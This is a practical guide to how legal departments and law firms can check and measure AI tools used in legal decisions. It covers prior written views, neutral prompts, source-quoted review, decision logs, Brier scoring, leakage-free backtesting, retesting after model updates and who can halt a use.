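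Across all the questions, the obstacles made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The published averages imply that they lowered workers' accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. A general counsel rarely knows how often a chatbot is wrong about a question like hers, but following bad advice on a large settlement may cost far more than missing a good suggestion.

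*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 130 people in Britain were given two puzzles, one of them the bat-and-ball problem. People without ChatGPT got 33% right, and those who could consult it from the start got 49%. A third group answered alone first and could then answer again with ChatGPT. They scored 38% on the first attempt and 67% on the second.

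The third group sent about twice as many prompts per person, which probably explains much of the gain. Trying the puzzle alone may have shown them that they needed help. They also saw each puzzle twice. The experiment shows that deciding first can help people use good advice, but because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, it doesn't show that deciding first protects them from bad advice.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of bad advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Its mistake harmed people's judgments more when they saw its assessment before giving their own. Part of this difference may come from the study's design, since advice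 can't affect a judgment someone has already given.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen that more closely resembles the lawyer writing down a probability. People estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate before seeing an algorithm's figure and again afterwards were the most accurate.

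The evidence on professionals is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found a higher risk of anchoring when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Making their own decision first took about the same time overall. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three methods meant to make people think for themselves failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Writing down a view before consulting the AI is still worth five minutes of a lawyer's time, but it gives only partial protection.

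Writing down an answer first can also make a lawyer stubborn. As Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge, people who notice a conflict between their answer and the AI's may use the extra thought to defend what they wrote. Naming in advance a fact that would change the recommendation may help, though none of these experiments tested that.

The note also lets the lawyer measure how far the AI moved her. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure called weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

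(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A lawyer who first estimates 70%, reads an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 55% has moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's estimate. If she can't name a fact or argument that justifies the change, she has probably deferred to the tool.

### Asking neutrally, then from each side

A neutral prompt gives the facts and leaves out "we", the result counsel hopes for, and words such as "weak". For the dismissed sales manager, counsel might write: "A company warned a sales manager in January for missing targets. In March she reported her director for false expense claims. Two weeks later he gave her a second warning, and in May the company dismissed her. Which facts would decide whether this was retaliation?" Counsel then opens two new conversations and asks for the company's best case in one and the manager's in the other.

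Neutral wording removes the hints that lead models to agree with their users. It can't supply facts counsel doesn't know, such as how the company treated the manager's two colleagues, but asking for the manager's best case may help uncover them.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult medical cases. Each model diagnosed each case twice, first from the facts alone and then from the same facts with a doctor's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the doctor's list of possible diagnoses left out the right one.

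The misleading list lowered the share of cases the model diagnosed correctly by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to about 30 points for the older GPT-4o. This precaution may therefore matter less with newer models, but asking a neutral question first takes only a minute.

Good reasoning from a doctor raised the same measure by about 20 points, partly because the models repeated the correct diagnosis they had been shown. A lawyer who always withholds her view would lose any similar benefit. She can ask a neutral question first, save the answer, and then add her own analysis. When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the doctor was uncertain, those models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. It is therefore safer for the lawyer to add "I'm unsure whether the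 limitation clause applies" than "the limitation clause applies".

After seeing the doctor's reasoning, the models also recommended more of the same next steps as the doctor. At least three steps matched in 54% of the simulations, up from 20%. A lawyer who has already told the tool her plan should give little weight to its recommending that plan.

Asking an AI tool for each side's case has less evidence behind it than asking a neutral question. It takes perhaps half an hour and produces two persuasive memos, and the lawyer may simply prefer the one that suits her. Comparing the facts the memos rely on is more useful than judging which reads better.

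### Asking for the contrary case and the missing facts

Once the lawyer has a provisional answer, she can ask the tool to look for weaknesses in it. One useful prompt is "Assume we followed this recommendation and regretted it a year later. What happened?" She can also ask for every fact missing from the file that could change the advice, along with the person or document most likely to supply it. The second prompt is probably more valuable because it gives her specific people to call and documents to check.

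The evidence for this practice is weak. Litigators who listed reasons why they might lose were no less optimistic afterwards. An AI tool could offer reasons they had missed, though even the top-scoring model in *DLawBench* left out many of the questions legal experts wanted asked. *AI Watchdog* cites a more encouraging experiment, in which people judged information better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question instead of explaining it. A lawyer could ask for "the five questions a sceptical director would ask" and answer them herself.

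The lawyer should judge the argument against a model's recommendation by the facts it raises, not by whether the model changes its recommendation. Lopez and colleagues found that some models easily changed their answers when a doctor disagreed, while others hardly changed theirs, and that misleading arguments could change the answers of even the more consistent models. A change after one objection therefore does not show that the original recommendation was wrong.

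The main drawback is distraction. A chatbot can produce twenty objections in seconds, many of them trivial, and a lawyer who investigates them all may miss a deadline. She can limit the work by investigating only the objections that, if true, would reverse the recommendation.

### Checking claims against quoted sources

A lawyer can ask the tool to quote the passage behind each factual or legal claim, then open the original document and read the passage in context. This practice has the best evidence from legal work.

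*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built with judges and attorneys of the Los Angeles court. A plaintiff wins by default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt cases, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking a file that averages 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements.

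The tool, called the Default Assistant, checks each requirement in four steps:

1. It retrieves the pages most likely to be relevant.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since replaced by newer models, picks out quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. Software looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find.
4. GPT-4.1 uses the remaining quotes to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that links to the pages.

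The third step keeps invented quotes from reaching the user, but not misreadings of real ones.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The table shows the share of correct decisions on five of the seven requirements and the average for all seven.

| What the students checked | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
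|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Whether the request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average for all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate and 25.9% faster. Their errors fell by almost half, from about 12% of decisions to about 6%. The accuracy gain sounds small because the students were already right most of the time. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, reported an accuracy gain of 5.6%.

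Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had decided correctly. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, and the improvements from good advice outweighed it. With the assistant, students caught 17 of the 18 requests that didn't match the complaint, compared with 11 without it. They caught 12 of the 19 faulty addresses with the assistant and 13 without it.

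These questions are unusually well suited to source checking because each has a yes-or-no answer and the evidence is somewhere in the file. A general counsel can use the same method to confirm that a contract caps damages at $5 million, but she can't determine from a quoted passage whether to accept $9 million. Quotes also reveal little about what the tool left out, and nothing about facts that are not in the file.

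### Asking a colleague who has not seen the answer

The lawyer gives a colleague the main documents and the question but withholds both the AI's answer and her own. The colleague reaches a view before they talk. In ordinary review, by contrast, the second person reads the first person's draft and misses what it left out.

Suppose an AI memo leaves out a serious risk, and a lawyer who reads it has a 50% chance of missing the risk too. If her colleague reads the same memo and misses whatever she missed, the chance that both overlook the risk is still 50%. If the colleague works only from the documents and would independently miss the risk 30% of the time, the chance falls to

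0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning explains why a second reader helps less after reading the AI's answer.

None of the experiments described here tested this practice with lawyers and AI. The executives whose share-price forecasts improved had talked in groups instead of working separately. To establish the right answers for their study, Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants review each case separately and used the majority's answer. Before the majority vote, the assistants agreed only 88% of the time on the hardest requirement. Trained people who read the same file will sometimes disagree even about a yes-or-no question, and a lawyer working alone won't find out where others would disagree.

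This practice takes more time than the others because another senior person must spend hours on it. It can also be hard to arrange, since a general counsel with a small team may need an outside lawyer, and a managing partner may struggle to find a partner whose own income doesn't depend on the decision. The practice makes sense for a large settlement or a merger, but not for a routine contract.

### Does human review catch the machine's errors?

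All five practices assume that a person can notice when the tool is wrong. Agudo and colleagues observe that laws and policies on automated decisions often assume the same. They describe RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials accept its ratings blindly, because the system may be right about the many prisoners it rates as low-risk. But officials don't see its error rate when they use it, so they have little to help them decide when to overrule it.

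In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that fluent answers and invented material can turn human oversight into a formality. She advises strong restraint in using generative AI for legal work, and points to a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained made-up quotes. Better models may not solve the problem, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as answers become more convincing.

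People also miss errors without AI. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 debt cases from requests for default judgment. Six had major defects that should have led the court to reject them, but it rejected none of them. The students show that human review can work when the reviewer has time and can see the evidence beside the claim. A general counsel who reads a ten-page memo on her phone before a board meeting has neither the time nor the evidence in view.

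A related objection is that people using AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Buçinca and colleagues list several studies with this result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in medicine, and doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them. The law students averaged 94% with the Default Assistant, which scored 93% alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

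This is a serious argument for letting the software do more of the routine checks. If a tool reviews thousands of leases more accurately than the lawyers who correct it, their corrections may make the review worse. The argument is weaker for decisions on settlements and investigations, because nobody has measured the tool's accuracy on them and the lawyer often has information the tool lacks. Her judgment is most useful when it draws on that information.

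### What checking costs

Checking an AI tool's work can use up the time the tool saves. Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to write a memo herself. She can get and read an AI tool's version in 30 minutes, but it contains 40 claims that each take eight minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours and 20 minutes, so she saves only ten minutes. If she checks only the ten claims that could change the decision, the whole job takes under two hours.

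That shortcut is risky because a lawyer may not recognise which claims matter. A sensible order is to check first any claim that would reverse the recommendation if it were false, then deadlines and sums of money, then any authority she plans to cite to a court. All of those authorities need checking, however minor they seem.

AI's effect on time varied with the task. In one of the medical trials in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 gave better care plans but took longer. Students with the Default Assistant saved about a minute and a half, even with checking, on a review that otherwise took just under six minutes. They saved the most time on points that required searching many pages, such as the date of the last payment, and only 7% on finding the debt agreement. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI where a person can verify an answer faster than produce one, which would include finding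 an indemnity in 300 contracts but not deciding whether a founder would accept an apology.

### Does deciding first waste the tool?

A lawyer who forms a view before consulting AI may give up some of the benefit of using it early. In the Minnesota trial, students who used Gemini on their first memo also wrote a better second memo without it. If a general counsel knows little about Brazilian employment law, her first probability estimate may be little more than a guess, and recording it could anchor her to a bad number.

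The medical evidence suggests that consulting AI can work either before or after forming one's own opinion. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whichever order they used.

A lawyer can first ask the tool to find and explain the law, then check the sources and write down her own view before asking the tool what the company should do. This keeps most of the benefit of consulting the tool early and still gives her an independent starting point. It is a reasonable compromise, but the experiments did not test it, because they compared whole tasks done in one order or the other.

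### A data breach, from Monday to Wednesday

Suppose a retailer's security team discovers on Monday that an intruder has copied a file with the email addresses and encrypted passwords of 60,000 customers. Suppose also that the law requires the company to notify customers if the intruder could read the passwords, and otherwise lets the company decide whether to notify them. The chief executive wants the general counsel's advice by Wednesday.

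She uses the company's confidential AI tool to find the law and explain it. Then she closes the tool and writes: "There is a 40% chance that we must notify. If we don't have to, I lean against notifying. I would change my mind if the intruder took the encryption key." She keeps the legal question separate from the business one.

On Monday afternoon she gives the tool the facts and the statute and asks which facts determine whether notice is required. In two new conversations, she asks for the company's best argument and then for the customers'. The company's argument relies on the encryption. The customers' argument raises the question of where the company kept the key, which the security report doesn't mention.

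She then asks the tool to assume that the company stayed silent and regretted it. Its answers include that the intruder might publish the file and that a contract with the company's payment provider might require separate notice. She asks who could supply the missing facts and calls the security engineer, who finds a copy of the key on the same server.

On Tuesday she checks the claims that could change her advice. The tool's summary gives the company 60 days to notify customers, but the current statute allows 30. The summary also says there is "no evidence" that the intruder opened the key. The report adds that the server had overwritten its access logs, so no record remained. The tool's statement is true, but it would have reassured the chief executive for no good reason.

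That evening she sends a colleague the statute, the report and the engineer's note, but not her own estimate or anything the tool wrote. He puts the chance that notice is compulsory at 75%, and by then her own estimate is 70%. The similar figures are some evidence that the estimate is sound because he worked separately, though both relied on the same report. He also points out that many customers will have used the same password elsewhere and could protect themselves if they knew, which neither she nor the tool had raised.

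On Wednesday she recommends telling customers. She explains to the chief executive that the key's location changed her mind, that she used an AI tool, and that nobody can establish whether the intruder read the passwords. He still has to decide what to tell customers and when, within the 30 days.

No experiment described here has tested this sequence as a whole. A real breach may also allow hours instead of days. If she has only an afternoon, she should still write the note, call the engineer and check the deadline in the statute. Her colleague can read the report meanwhile. The memos for each side can wait, because they take the longest to read and she would have the least time to question them.

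## How can a legal department or law firm tell whether its use of AI is reliable?

A legal department can better judge whether its AI tool is reliable if it decides which uses need close review, records the tool's advice and what happened next, and tests the tool on questions with known answers. One data breach handled well with the tool's help isn't enough evidence. The tool may be good on breach statutes but poor on employment contracts, or the general counsel may have been lucky to catch its mistakes.

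### Which decisions need the most review

A department can sort its uses of AI into tiers by how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether the organisation could undo the decision, and how easily a lawyer could check the answer.

| Tier | Example | Why it belongs there | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Listing the renewal dates in supplier contracts | A mistake usually costs little, and checking a date takes a minute | A lawyer checks a random sample each month |
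| Significant | Drafting a reply to a customer's $200,000 claim | The company can correct most mistakes later, but checking takes hours | The responsible lawyer opens every source the reply relies on |
| Critical | Accepting the supplier's $9 million settlement offer | The company can't take it back, and there is no right answer to check against | A written prior view, a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer, and an entry in the decision log |

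The most worrying of the three answers should determine the tier. A lawyer should check every appeal deadline, because checking takes a minute and missing one can end the case. Volume matters too, because a tool that misreads 2% of leases will get 100 wrong in a set of 5,000.

Published policies tend to sort uses by confidentiality and by product. The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS, 2025) lets its staff use one approved research product freely. They must consult the lawyer responsible for a matter before using any other platform on it, and on every platform they must leave out facts that could identify a client or a situation. For example, a lawyer may ask when a government owes a duty of confidence, but not whether the duty covers a program that an entrepreneur has just sent to a particular department. These rules protect secrets well, but they also rule out asking a chatbot whether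 to settle a particular dispute.

A template from a legal AI vendor, CaseMark's *Crafting an AI policy for your law firm* (2025), comes closer to tiers of review. It classes marketing copy and administrative tasks as green. Yellow uses need a department head's approval and a written risk assessment, and a governance board reviews any exception for a red use. CEB's *Using Generative AI in Legal Departments* (2025) lists summarising emails among the lower-risk uses. The risk is low for someone catching up after a holiday, but not if the emails are the main evidence of a bribe. The tier should therefore depend on the decision the output will inform rather than on the task.

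None of these policies offers evidence that tiers reduce errors. The case for tiers is mainly economic, because they direct lawyers' checking time to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. McQuillen and Potter (2026) warn in *A General Counsel's guide to AI in the legal function* that a subscription often costs less than everything else involved in using the tool, including the hours lawyers spend checking and correcting its output.

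### What goes in a decision log

A decision log records each critical decision in the same form. This invented entry comes from the $20 million lawsuit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question asked | How likely is the judge to admit the accountant's report, and why? |
| Lawyer's prior view | 50%; fight only if the judge excludes it |
| Tool and version | Product, model name shown on screen, date, web search on or off |
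| Advice | 70%, because the judge admitted similar reports in two earlier cases |
| Final choice and reason | Wait for the ruling; moved to 65% after reading both cases |
| Outcome | The judge admitted the report, and the company settled for $9 million |

The prior view shows whether the tool changed anything, and the outcome lets someone score the forecast. AGS asks for less, requiring its staff to record the platform, questions, answers and date whenever they rely on AI in a matter. Those records would help reconstruct events after a complaint, but they wouldn't show whether the advice was good.

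The *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026) tells British government lawyers to place the chance that a legal challenge would succeed in one of four bands: below 30%, 30–50%, 50–70% and above 70%. They estimate separately how likely anyone is to bring a challenge. The guidance is not about AI, but a legal department could copy the practice, because nobody can score a phrase such as "reasonable prospects" against the outcome. The department should log the exact figure, since 5% and 29% fall in the same band, and keep the old figure when a lawyer revises it.

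An opponent may ask for the log. DLA Piper's *How can in-house lawyers use Generative AI responsibly and effectively?* (2026) argues that in-house lawyers can keep privilege when they use AI for legal advice, if they treat it like a trainee working under their direction. That argument is weaker for a log that exists mainly to evaluate software. A department can reduce the risk by keeping the reasons in the matter's legal file and recording only the matter number, probabilities, tool and result on a separate score sheet. A court could still order the company to hand over the score sheet, but it would reveal much less than the full log.

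Keeping no records is also risky, because the department then can't show that a lawyer exercised judgment. Miller (2026), in *How to Safeguard Human Judgment in Legal AI Adoption*, says lawyers need a process they can "explain, replicate, and defend". She works for LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, but courts and regulators may well ask for the same thing. The Professional Liability Fund, Oregon's malpractice insurer, tells firms in its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) to clarify their rules on chat history and data retention. A firm should do so before any dispute arises.

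### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability and y is the result. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores of a lawyer and an AI tool on five invented cases.

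| Event | Result | Lawyer | Squared gap | Tool | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses a claim | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Regulator opens an investigation | No | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Supplier accepts an offer | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Judge admits a report | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Former employee sues | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.158** | | **0.140** |

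The tool has the better score only because of one case, an investigation that never took place. The lawyer did at least as well in the other four.

A score also needs a sensible benchmark. A company that wins 90% of its small claims can score 0.09 by forecasting 90% every time. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the company choose which claims to fight. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the usual measures can fail to reward good forecasting.

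### Why one department learns slowly

Suppose a department collects 20 forecasts of 80%. If the forecasts are sound, about 16 of the events should happen, but chance will move that number. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = 0.175

or about 17 percentage points either way. Even with a perfectly calibrated tool, anything from 13 to 19 events would be unremarkable. If the tool were overconfident and its "80%" events really happened 65% of the time, the department would expect 13, which it couldn't confidently distinguish from bad luck.

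Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 246 forecasts that give an 80% probability. A general counsel who made one such forecast for each of six large settlements a year would need about 41 years to make that many.

A general counsel can learn faster whether an AI tool is reliable by testing its forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a judge will dismiss part of a claim or whether the other side will reply by June. These forecasts can be checked even if the case later settles without a verdict. But forecasting replies well doesn't prove that a tool can value a lawsuit.

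Pooling forecasts helps more. A large law firm can combine forecasts from hundreds of lawyers, and companies could share score sheets through an insurer or a trade association. They would need to define events the same way, and to include every forecast because people prefer to report their successes. They should also count related cases cautiously, since forty claims about the same clause before the same judge may provide little more information than one.

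Companies could start with their outside firms. According to The Practice, 86% of participants at the Harvard workshop on measuring AI called the quality and accuracy of those firms' work important, but nearly half didn't require the firms to report on their use of AI. The main obstacle to measurement was a lack of earlier data for comparison.

### Testing on closed matters

A department can get many results quickly by testing the tool on closed matters. Someone gives the tool the file as it stood on the day of the decision, asks for the probability of an outcome and compares the answer with what happened.

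A model tested on a decided case may use the ruling instead of predicting it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that gave an outcome in a court case a probability of zero, and the outcome did not occur. The model had used the ruling, and when the researchers blocked material from after the forecast date, its estimate rose to 15%.

Telling a model to ignore information from its training doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. The models kept 52% of their advantage on questions whose answers were probably in their training data. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so a lawyer who read it would have found little wrong.

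The effect also appeared when two models answered the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024. On questions that neither model's training data could have covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why a model that only partly remembers the outcome of a past event can look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, the model would have given a 60% chance to an event that did happen. The squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared gap falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

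Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is a common check for memorised answers, but it can wrongly suggest memorisation. In one test, four of five leading models looked as if they had memorised answers, even though every question had been settled after their cutoffs. Models have more information about the world near the end of their training, so they score better on events from that period even without having seen the results.

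Other evidence suggests that memory may matter less for ordinary court cases. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which covers six European legal systems, found no sign that models were more accurate on decisions that could have been in their training data, though it couldn't rule out memory. In *All Leaks Count*, legal forecasts relied less on leaked information, on average, than other kinds of forecasts. The risk is probably greatest for famous cases.

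The case file can also reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied British employment tribunal decisions, where the judge writes up the facts after deciding the case and the wording contains clues to the outcome. The system performed almost as well after the researchers removed these clues from the training texts, so removing them need not ruin the test.

A legal department can take these precautions:

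1. Use every matter of one kind that ended after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the safe limit because stated training cutoffs are unreliable.
2. Remove documents written after the decision date, including later notes on older documents.
3. Turn off web search, because date filters let later information through.
4. Run each file twice, once with the names, places and amounts changed. A large difference suggests that the model recognised the case.

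*Commit or Abstain?* shows how to interpret the last test. One model, Jev 1.14, clearly knew some of the cases, since it chose the right legal holding 45% of the time from a citation alone, compared with 20% for guessing. But its accuracy with the full passage fell only from 78.8% to 77.1% when invented names replaced the real ones, so it didn't depend on that knowledge.

Private settlements are useful here because a model is unlikely to have been trained on unpublished terms. The release-date rule is harder to follow, because the provider may have replaced the model by the time 50 disputes have ended after its release.

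### Retesting after an update

Providers also change models without announcing it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. Ordinary randomness could explain a single failure, but a user can't easily tell whether it was that or a change to the model.

A new version of an AI model can be worse than the old one at a particular task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested the same instructions on successive versions of four model families. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search, which resembles the first review of documents in a lawsuit. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, agreement with human graders on a 2019 test fell from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions but rose from 39%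 to 45% with another.

A model update that improves overall accuracy can still introduce new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than its predecessor, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. These were web passages, so the figures won't carry over to legal documents, but they are still hard to reconcile with McQuillen and Potter's claim that the underlying models are now largely a commodity.

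Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a sign of which answers a model update had made wrong. In tests on small open models, no sign worked best across all tasks and updates. A model's confidence helped identify these errors in multiple-choice questions, but was less helpful for harder mathematics and code. Lawyers therefore have to run their old questions again after an update.

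A legal department or law firm needs a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures and rerunning the set whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. Chishti and colleagues group the questions by risk and give each group its own pass mark, so that better drafting can't make up for worse answers on deadlines. If an update corrects eight answers and breaks six, the number of correct answers rises by two, but a lawyer should read the six before anyone relies on the new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises users to stay on a specific model version where the provider allows it, so that they can test a new version before switching.

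Two law firms have published tests of this kind. In Linklaters' *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*, senior lawyers gave marks out of 10 for answers to 50 hard questions. The best score rose from 4.4 for Google's Bard in October 2023 to 6.4 for OpenAI's o1 in the next round. Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark seven models on 30 questions about Australian law, and found that quality varied from question to question. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

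Few departments can ask 23 senior lawyers to grade an AI tool's answers after every update, so most test questions should have short answers that a paralegal can check, with a handful left for senior lawyers. Questions also become less useful over time. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian cases, is no longer used to test new models because their scores became too similar to tell them apart. Linklaters published its questions and answers, so later models may have trained on them. A department should keep its own questions private and add new ones each year.

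This research shows that updates can cause failures, but not that retesting reduces legal departments' mistakes. Chishti and colleagues used only 25 coding prompts in their trial and chose the pass marks by intuition.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as the wrong notice period in the retailer's AI summary. Lawyers correct AI work often enough that most departments probably have near misses to learn from, even if they have not recorded them.

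An error report can take two minutes. It should say what the tool got wrong, how someone noticed and what would have happened if no one had. The department or firm then adds the error to its fixed set of test questions.

The number of error reports is hard to interpret without the number of uses. If a department receives 12 reports from 400 uses in one quarter and 20 from 1,000 in the next, the rate has fallen from 3% to 2%. The rate could also fall because people have stopped looking for errors or are afraid to report them. A partner who pasted in a false citation has a reason not to report it, so it helps if the managing partner reports one of their own mistakes first.

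Aviation and medicine have long used near-miss reporting, but none of the studies described here tested it in legal work. It also leaves out errors that nobody caught.

### Training and working without the tool

Pakistani judges who received targeted training used their AI tool far more than judges who took a general course, but this doesn't show that training helps anyone catch mistakes. Miller recommends giving one trusted colleague responsibility for training. At the Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin, according to IDM, junior lawyers learn to question sources as well as legal content.

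Lawyers also need to keep the skills they use to check the tool. All eight groups at the Harvard workshop worried that these skills would fade. Today's General Counsel's *How to Set Standards So AI Tools Don’t Replace Human Legal Judgment* proposes that lawyers always be able to explain their reasoning. This standard is reasonable, but it is a weak test of whether lawyers have kept those skills, because they can learn to repeat the tool's reasons.

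A department could find out more by having each reviewer handle one contract or memo a month without AI. It could also plant errors in AI drafts, with a colleague holding the corrected version so that no error reaches a client. If a reviewer finds only four of ten planted errors, that reviewer's signature is not much of a safeguard. How often to do this is a guess, because none of the studies here measured it with lawyers. Practice without AI also has a more immediate use, because it helps the department keep working if it has to switch the tool off.

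### Who can stop a use

Participants in the Harvard workshop most often answered "no single owner" when asked who was responsible for measuring AI's impact. In a department without a single owner, several people may notice a problem and each expect someone else to act.

Any lawyer should be free to stop using a tool on their own matter. One named person, with a deputy, should be able to stop a particular use of AI across the organisation on the same day. This would normally be the general counsel in a company, while in a law firm it should be the partner in charge of risk rather than the partner who pushed to buy the tool. A managing partner who has promised clients a discount because of AI has an incentive to keep using it, and should have to give written reasons for overruling a decision to stop.

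A department can stop a use of AI more easily if it has agreed the grounds in advance. These might include a false authority that reaches a court or client, failure on a group of test questions, or a change to the provider's confidentiality terms. A poor Brier score on 20 forecasts should lead to a closer look rather than a stop, because it could easily be due to chance. The department can stop only the use that failed, since a tool that fails on Brazilian employment law may still be good at finding renewal dates. It can allow the failed use again once the tool passes a new test.

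None of this works if lawyers use tools that nobody has listed. The law firm FRB, which released its AI policy for anyone to copy, calls a policy "necessary but not sufficient" and says the first step after it should be an inventory of AI uses.
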